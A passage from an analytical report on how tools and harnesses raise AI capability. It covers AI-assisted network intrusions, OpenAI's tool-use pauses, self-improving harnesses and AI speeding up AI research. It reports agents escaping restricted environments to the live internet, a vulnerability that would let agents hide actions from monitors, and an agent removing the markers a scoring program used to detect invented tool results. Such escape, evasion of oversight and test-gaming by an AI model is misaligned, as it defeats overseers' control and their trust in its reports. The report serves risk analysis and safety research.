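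An attacker would face obstacles that the simulations leave out. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network. The results show that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has access.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a group using Claude to break into organisations. Dickson (2025) notes that the group's reported link to the Chinese state was Anthropic's own assessment. The attackers had built a framework from Claude Code and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. According to passages quoted by the security blog mbgsec (2025), the framework had Claude break complicated attacks into separate tasks and run them without a person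 directing each one.

The group mainly used open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of its own. Anthropic discussed the case again in a June 2026 study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* compares such AI agents to Cobalt Strike, a program for legitimate security tests that ransomware groups have used for years.

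Attackers had all these security tools before they had Claude. The coding agent let a model operate them, decide what to try next and interpret the results. This is an example of the second link, because Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers and the group only had to add a framework around it. We can't tell from this case how much of the harm was due to the agent, because nobody knows what the same people would have done in the same time without it.

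Rebholz (2025), who writes for a security company, repeats Anthropic's statement that the group automated up to 90% of its attack. He doubts that the techniques were new. He thinks AI makes attacks faster and lets attackers run more of them, but doesn't change their methods. The 90% figure measures how much of the work was automated, not how often the attacks succeeded.

mbgsec was harsher, dismissing part of the report as nonsense. The blog also objected to Anthropic's ability to read customers' sessions when the company describes people who get around its safeguards as malicious. Another weak point is Anthropic's claim that the case probably reflects how people use other companies' models too. Anthropic concedes that it can see only how people use Claude.

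The case matters for how developers test models, even if all the techniques were old. Shortly before the report, specialists had judged Sonnet 4.5 unable to carry out advanced or mostly autonomous cyber operations. They may have been right, but a campaign of simple operations doesn't require a model that can carry out advanced ones.

### OpenAI's pauses on tool use

If tools let a model turn its knowledge into attacks, a developer can reduce the danger by removing those tools. OpenAI has done this twice. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each piece of work separately.

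Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring to go with the restrictions. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

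In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

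When OpenAI resumed training its frontier models, it gave them fewer tools and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and that the agents found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

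An outside review earlier in 2026 was less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its safeguards in regular use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

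OpenAI wanted to contain its agents, and slowing the growth of their abilities was a side effect. The episode shows how hard it has become to separate tools from training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have to use tools during training, so stopping tool use also stops much of the training. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

Restrictions on tools are much harder to apply outside a single company. Incalmo is about 8,000 lines of Python that anyone can download. Singer and colleagues released it because they expect tools like it to help defenders more than attackers, as they believe similar tools have before. A company can still control access to its models. For example, Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in OpenAI's API blocked the attacks. An API safeguard doesn't work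 for models whose weights are public.

### Would a halt to training be enough?

Proposals to slow AI development usually concern the training of new models. One objection is that a halt to training would leave everyone free to improve the tools around existing models. If every company had stopped training after Sonnet 4, anyone who tested that model on the 40 networks with a command line would have thought it nearly harmless. A small research team could still have used Incalmo to take it from 3 networks to 37. Davidson and colleagues raised the same concern about rules for large training runs.

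The reply is that improvements to a fixed model run out. Suppose the existing models, with today's tools, are at level *L* on some scale of hacking skill, and better tools could eventually add *G*. During a halt, nobody can get beyond

L + G.

A halt may delay a dangerous capability below that level but can't prevent it, while a capability above that level requires new models. If *G* is 8 points, agents will reach a threshold 6 points away during a long halt, but not one 20 points away.

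How far tools could replace new models depends on the size of *G*. On AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.7 months, a two-year halt would forgo about 5.1 doublings of the time horizon (24/4.7), so tooling would have to lengthen the horizon about 34-fold to compensate. Raising the token limit lengthened it about sevenfold in AISI's tests, equivalent to 13 months of the trend, but nobody has shown that a better general harness would supply the rest. The three ways of organising Opus 4.6 made no verified difference.

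The reply is weakest on specialised tools. Incalmo's gain was large because its programs did things the models couldn't, and nobody knows how many more such programs people could write. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 reached every target on only 9 networks, partly because it sometimes stopped after the first success and partly because the toolkit handled some network layouts badly. Singer and colleagues thought better software could help with both problems. *G* may therefore be considerable for hacking with known vulnerabilities. It is harder for tools to help find new ones, because nobody can write an unknown flaw into a program.

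The effect of a halt also depends on whether it covers post-training or only the training of large new models. AISI noticed a jump between two versions of Mythos Preview, without the release of a new model, and Mu and colleagues found that a better tool can be useless until a model has trained with it. If post-training continued, companies could teach their models to use each new tool, and *G* would be much larger. If post-training stopped too, some new tools would not help until training resumed. The first models trained after the halt could then improve quickly, because developers would already have better tools to train them with.

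Halting all training would therefore be most effective against capabilities that today's models are far from having. To prevent attacks that a current model could carry out with better tools, a government would also have to control who can use the model and what it can access, much as OpenAI did in its own research clusters.

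## AI systems that improve their own harness

An agent that writes software can also rewrite its own harness, so agents could do some of the work of improving tools during a halt to training. If each better harness made the agent better at the next rewrite, harness improvements would raise the rate of progress instead of giving a one-time gain. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that such loops improved agents, but the gains were usually smaller on tasks the agents hadn't practised on, and there is little sign that improvement keeps speeding up.

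In the basic loop, a model with fixed weights proposes a change to the harness. A test program runs the new version on a set of tasks, and the better version becomes the basis for the next change. One improvement can help produce the next only if the improved agent proposes the next change. In many systems, a separate agent that never changes does this instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the rewrite would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tested each rewrite on programming tasks instead. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. It may change its own code, including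 its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the model or the rules for choosing which agents to develop further.

Each round produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's o1 reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which creates the new agent.
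4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick the weak agent as the strong one.

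Letting the system build on agents other than the top scorer gives ideas that don't help at first a chance to pay off later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, and its ancestors included two agents that had done worse than their parents. When the system always picked the top scorer, it reached only 39.7%.

The changes were sensible but fairly ordinary. The agent added the ability to view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. It then scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a very basic agent, so much of the 30-point gain came from catching up with what human developers had already done. The better agents also cost more to run, so some of the gain came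 from extra spending.

A comparison with a fixed improver gives the best evidence of a growth effect. When the original agent made all the changes, the system reached 39.0%. Letting improved agents make them added 11 points and raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 33% to 51%. On Polyglot, a cheaper test in several programming languages, the system scored 38% with self-improvement and 28% without it. Three runs of the full system on that test gave similar results, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. But on SWE-bench the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000, so the difference might be smaller with equal budgets.

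Zhang and colleagues also put other models in the finished harnesses:

| Test | Model | Starting harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
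| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench harness clearly helped other models, but the Polyglot harness barely did, perhaps because it made up for weaknesses that only o3-mini had. The SWE-bench harness also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the harness that the system had developed on Polyglot did. The Polyglot harness raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

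A loop that keeps whatever scores well can also keep ways of cheating. When o1 proposed improvements, it could see the hidden tests that decided whether a solution was correct. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers. But an agent did cheat in a side experiment that tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. It removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. Later agents could have inherited this change if nobody had noticed it.

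### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to make the changes. The team, mostly from Stanford, built a system that searches for a program to decide what a model sees at each step, including its instructions, memory and any worked examples. A typical search tries about 60 versions in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

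Claude Code can read the code, scores and full records of every earlier version. On a test of sorting texts into categories, the median proposal reached 50.0% accuracy with the records and 34.6% without them. Summaries of the records hardly improved accuracy.

The table compares the results with the best existing alternative in each case, nearly all of them designed by people.

| Task | Best alternative | Meta-Harness |
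|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts, three datasets used in the search | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Sorting texts, nine new datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| Command-line tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 81.8% from that agent's published code, and the next-best agent scored 75.3%. The search started from a harness that scored 74.7% with Opus and improved it by 1.7 points, or one or two of the 89 tasks. It also developed the harness on the same 89 tasks used to score it. The results on the nine new datasets are better evidence that a search can beat human designers, though its lead there was only 2.9 points. The mathematics harness improved results for all five models, four of which were not used in the search.

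*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that Meta-Harness relies on an outside model to design another model's harness. Claude Code, which does the designing, keeps the same harness throughout the search, so finding a better harness in one round doesn't make it a better designer in the next. Meta-Harness can therefore produce a level effect with few resources. It would find better harnesses as coding agents improve, but those agents would have to improve by other means.

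### Practised tasks and new tasks

Held-out tasks are tasks that play no part in building or choosing a harness. They matter because a search that tries many versions will find some that score well by luck. If 20 harnesses are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high. A harness can also come to rely on tricks that work only on the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in their search, but only 16.5 points on the full set.

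Performance on held-out tasks matters even more for a growth effect than for an ordinary product, because each further improvement to a harness is a new task. Tricks that work only on old tasks don't help the agent make the next improvement.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a method similar to Meta-Harness on command-line tasks in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). They let it practise on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version of the harness, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. In another comparison, they gave each method the same number of attempts and no access to the answers. Making five attempts with the original harness and letting the model choose the best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while rewriting the harness lowered it from 68.2% to 67.4%.

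Agents had more success when they adapted a harness to a single ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% this way, compared with 43.3% when it could only refine its play. This is closer to writing tools during a task than to building a better harness for general use. It could still matter for hacking, because an attacker who gets clear feedback from one target doesn't need a harness that works on others.

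*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether lasting improvements to a harness carry over from some games to others. Each model built a harness almost from nothing, played five ARC-AGI-3 games with it, studied the records and revised the harness. It then played, studied and revised once more. The study held out another 20 games. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each produced three harnesses, and testing the three versions of each harness on all 25 games took 2,025 evaluations. Lehmann and Vahdati work at universities in Dresden and Hannover. Lehmann also works at Amazon but did the study outside that job.

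The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games and by 2.80 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a sizable gain. On the held-out games, 15 of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse.

Some revisions changed the score substantially. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol relaxed a self-imposed limit on decisions and improved the harness's memory, among other changes, and the held-out score rose from 29 to 54. In another case, Sol replaced a continuous history with short notes. Over two revisions, the cost per game fell from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22. The lost history may not have caused the drop in score, because several things changed at once, but Astra also did much worse in the harness that discarded its reasoning.

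The models could have left a harness alone when a change wasn't worth making, but they never did. The main result therefore omits the usual step of keeping the better version. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked whichever version had scored best on the practice games, the held-out gain rose from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but the larger gain is still a good reason not to read the main result as proof that self-improvement fails.

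The gains were small even though the models had a lot of room to improve. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40% on the held-out games in its own revised harnesses, but it scored 100% on the same games in Tycho, a harness developed under human direction. Tycho's developers had used all the public games to choose between designs, and Tycho called the model hundreds of times per game, compared with about 18 times in Opus's own harnesses. Even so, much better harnesses were possible. Opus didn't find them, but GPT-6 Astra did, and its harnesses ended up scoring between 93% and 98%.

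### Does each improvement lead to a bigger one?

A simple model shows what would separate a level effect from a growth effect. Suppose the first round of changes gains *g* points, and every later round gains a fraction *r* of what the round before it gained. After *n* rounds, the total is

g(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If *r* is below 1, the total approaches a limit of g/(1 − r). If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds *g* points. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table assumes the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no maximum.

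| r | After 2 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 21 | 573 | none |

After two rounds of revision, it is hard to tell whether improvement will soon level off or continue without limit. In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, the average held-out scores were 24.54, 25.87 and 27.34, so the first revision gained 1.33 points and the second gained 1.47. Dividing the second gain by the first gives an *r* of 1.1, which would mean unlimited growth. But the uncertainty in the total gain is several times larger than either gain, so *r* could be almost anything.

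The results of longer searches look more like diminishing returns. On its text-sorting test, Meta-Harness matched the best rival search method's final score of 45.6% after four candidates, and all its remaining candidates added only 11 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made every change. They lasted longer when improved agents made the changes, which suggests a higher *r*, but 80 rounds weren't enough to show where the gains would stop. Percentage scores also have to level off near 100%, so a curve that flattens there is weak evidence about *r*, but the best agent reached only 50%.

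Newer systems are designed to raise *r* directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that rates each agent by all of its descendants. This makes sense because an agent that is good at programming may not be good at improving itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that makes the improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do.

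The cost of testing is another limit. Lehmann and Vahdati spent about $1,350 on having models write and revise the harnesses, and about $16,000 on playing the games. They estimate that testing every version ten times, to separate real gains from luck, would have cost about $145,000. An agent much better at thinking of improvements would still need the tests, unless it could also predict which changes would work.

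With a fixed model, *r* probably has to fall below 1 eventually, because better tools can't take the model beyond the limit of L + G. But a self-improving harness could approach that limit sooner. If a search takes hours or weeks to find what human developers would have found in a year, a halt to training leaves less time before the easy gains are used up.

If training continues, companies can run a new search for each new model. If every search adds about the same number of points, that is still a level effect. A growth effect would require the searches to add more with each generation, or the agents to speed up model training, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. The evidence on whether stronger models gain more is mixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench harness added 40 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on command-line tasks, Meta-Harness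 beat one of the harnesses it started from by 3.9 points with Haiku 4.5 and by 1.7 with the stronger Opus 4.6.

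## Coding agents inside AI companies

A harness that rewrites itself still runs on the same model, so the larger worry is that agents with good tools help AI companies finish the next model sooner. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it credited most of the acceleration to AI. This is the best evidence so far for a growth effect, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from tools rather than better models.

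### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an early case of an agent speeding up the training of the models it runs on. It is a harness that uses Gemini models to search for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the search, which goes roughly like this:

1. A person writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt.
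2. The harness draws on its database of earlier programs to build a prompt.
3. The model writes changes to the code.
4. The harness compiles each new version, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best working versions go into the database, and the search returns to step 2.

The harness also keeps some variety in the database, for example in program length, so that it doesn't only refine the current best program.

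Google used AlphaEvolve on data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels for matrix multiplication, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). A kernel is a small program that does a basic calculation on an AI chip, and training a model involves repeatedly multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%.

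If a component takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the fraction of time saved is

p × (1 − 1/s).

With *s* at 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out another limit in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however good the search is. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" that stall once the parts of training that AI can't improve account for most of the cost.

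Fifty separate savings of 1% would together shorten training by about 40%. But finding each one requires a problem that a program can score, and setting up such problems takes skilled work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

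Anthropic has published more about its internal use of agents than about any single component of them. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

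Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1%, by contrast, came from code that Google's engineers had already worked hard on.

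A third measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, covers research more broadly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic derived the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating.

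| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who measured it | Did the harness stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic | No, Claude Code was new |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1×, 2024 | 8×, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | No, Claude Code was new |
| Speed-up on the training-code task | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 | Anthropic | Not stated |
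| Research led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic | Not stated |

The training-code task comes closest to isolating the model's contribution. Anthropic calls it a like-for-like comparison, but doesn't say whether each model had the same harness, time or number of tokens. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of the research but did it no faster than people would have, the index would rise as much as if Claude had been faster, but the next model would arrive no sooner.

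### From eight times the code to twice the research

At METR, Kwa (2026) estimated what eight times as much code means for research. His simplest model assumes that coding used to take up a fraction *β* of a researcher's time and that the rest of the job goes no faster than before. If code output rises by a factor *M*, the researcher's total output rises by a factor

U = M^β.

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, researchers produce about 2.8 times as much. As with the kernel, the overall gain is smaller, here because the pace of progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rough estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace is proportional to U^0.55 when computing power stays the same. Progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

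Kwa's central estimate for researchers was about 2.5 times, though he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The eightfold figure could be inflated. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that factor, researchers produce only about twice as much. People also write things they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a tool at METR, cited by Kwa, that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. However, the estimate leaves out any help with reading, planning and writing, which could make it too low.

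Staff members' own estimates are much higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, the average estimate among staff using the best internal model was about 12 times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By Greenblatt's formula, a factor of 12 would make overall progress nearly four times as fast, about double the speedup that Anthropic's benchmark scores show.

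METR had already found how unreliable such impressions can be. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That result is now out of date, since the developers used tools and models from early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI.

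According to Kwa, METR could not repeat the randomised trial with newer agents because developers by then were too unwilling to do some of their work without AI. This suggests that the tools had become useful, but the developers whom AI slowed down in 2025 had also thought it was helping them. Developers who refuse to work without AI probably also gain the most from it, so a trial that leaves them out would tend to understate the benefit.

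### METR's estimate of a doubling

Anthropic's view of how much AI was speeding up its overall pace changed during 2026. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration well short of a sustained doubling. By September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

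From mid-August to late October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought scores could have risen 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

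METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, not through work AI did alone.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

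The baseline is another weak point, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. This is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities, because hacking is also easy to check and much of AI research consists of trying to raise a score. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as a "narrow" acceleration, in which models get better quickly at optimising algorithms without becoming much more useful to the rest of the economy.

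The finding also matters for rules that take effect only when AI can do research by itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to METR, the standard was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". Asking staff to consider better tools was sensible, but building and testing those tools would provide much stronger evidence than 16 people's guesses. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that the argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before full automation. METR reported such an acceleration in November.

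### Review, computing power and the choice of experiments

If agents produce so much more code, something else must be limiting progress. At Anthropic, one limit was human review, because people couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company applied this check to past changes, it estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Tooling like this could speed up research without a new model, though someone still has to find the bugs Claude misses.

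Computing power is harder to replace with software. An agent may write an experiment in minutes and then wait days for chips to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of models, and the rest for experiments and other runs that never became products. If chips are the main constraint, writing experiments ten times as fast mostly makes the queue longer. Faster kernels would help because they let the same chips run more experiments.

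Researchers do not yet know how far extra labour can make up for scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from past prices was inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the labour, twice the computing power, or both.

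The third obstacle is deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, and had Claude models propose alternatives. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

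Making experiments easier to run can help less than expected if people don't get better at choosing which ones to run. A commenter on Kwa's note wrote that they could now test more product ideas more quickly, but found good ones about as often as before.

Agents do best when a person has already made the main choices. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they do for AlphaEvolve. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

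METR saw no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

### Can the acceleration feed itself?

Faster progress this year could lead to still faster progress next year, because better models make better research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

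- The return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if they reach the same capability with less training compute.
- The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms.
- The gain in research productivity from more capable models.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch index. To close the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research productivity by 1%, so a full point has to raise it by

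1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, though it seems to be getting stronger.

METR's doubling is consistent with this, because progress can speed up a great deal while people keep adding chips and improving their tools, even if it would no longer accelerate if they stopped.

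A loop of this strength still amplifies each improvement. Suppose a better harness makes researchers 1% more productive from now on. In the model, algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient than they would have been. The resulting better models add another 0.6%, the next ones add 0.36%, and the total approaches 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. Progress speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate with a lasting lead. One good tool therefore has a level effect, though one larger than its immediate benefit. A growth effect requires tools that keep improving or a loop strength above 1.

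This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The figure of tripling each year covers algorithmic progress in only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole of training. With the other numbers unchanged, this raises the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lowers the required 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would be more than enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort to get the same progress, the return to research is lower and the loop is weaker.

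They also leave out revenue from this calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

### How much of the speed-up comes from tools?

None of these figures separates the effect of better tools from that of better models. METR's 80% is the contribution of AI as a whole, and during the same year Anthropic's researchers received both better models and better software to run them. Kwa's estimate and the 9% also combine the two effects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital instead of labour. These measures would show how far AI is taking over the work, but not whether tools or models were responsible.

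Code output per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, even as Claude improved. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions from a chat window. It rose faster in 2026, when newer models could work alone for longer. This fits the view that basic tools were necessary and that later gains came mostly from models. But Anthropic released Claude Code together with a new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so even the 2025 rise could have come from either the tool or the model.

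Claude Code did about as well as METR's simple harness in the time-horizon tests, which suggests that its finer details contribute little. But the agents in those tests worked alone, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly use Claude as an assistant. A tool that makes it easier to give instructions, check results or supervise ten agents at once could speed up a researcher without raising any agent's score.

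The range of possible effects is wide. Suppose Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace. The table shows how much sooner Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability that was 24 months away at the old pace, depending on how much of AI's contribution would disappear without the tooling.

| Share of AI's contribution lost without the tooling | Pace without it | Months to the capability without it | Months saved by the tooling |
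|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 12 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.92 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15 | 3 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 20 | 8 |

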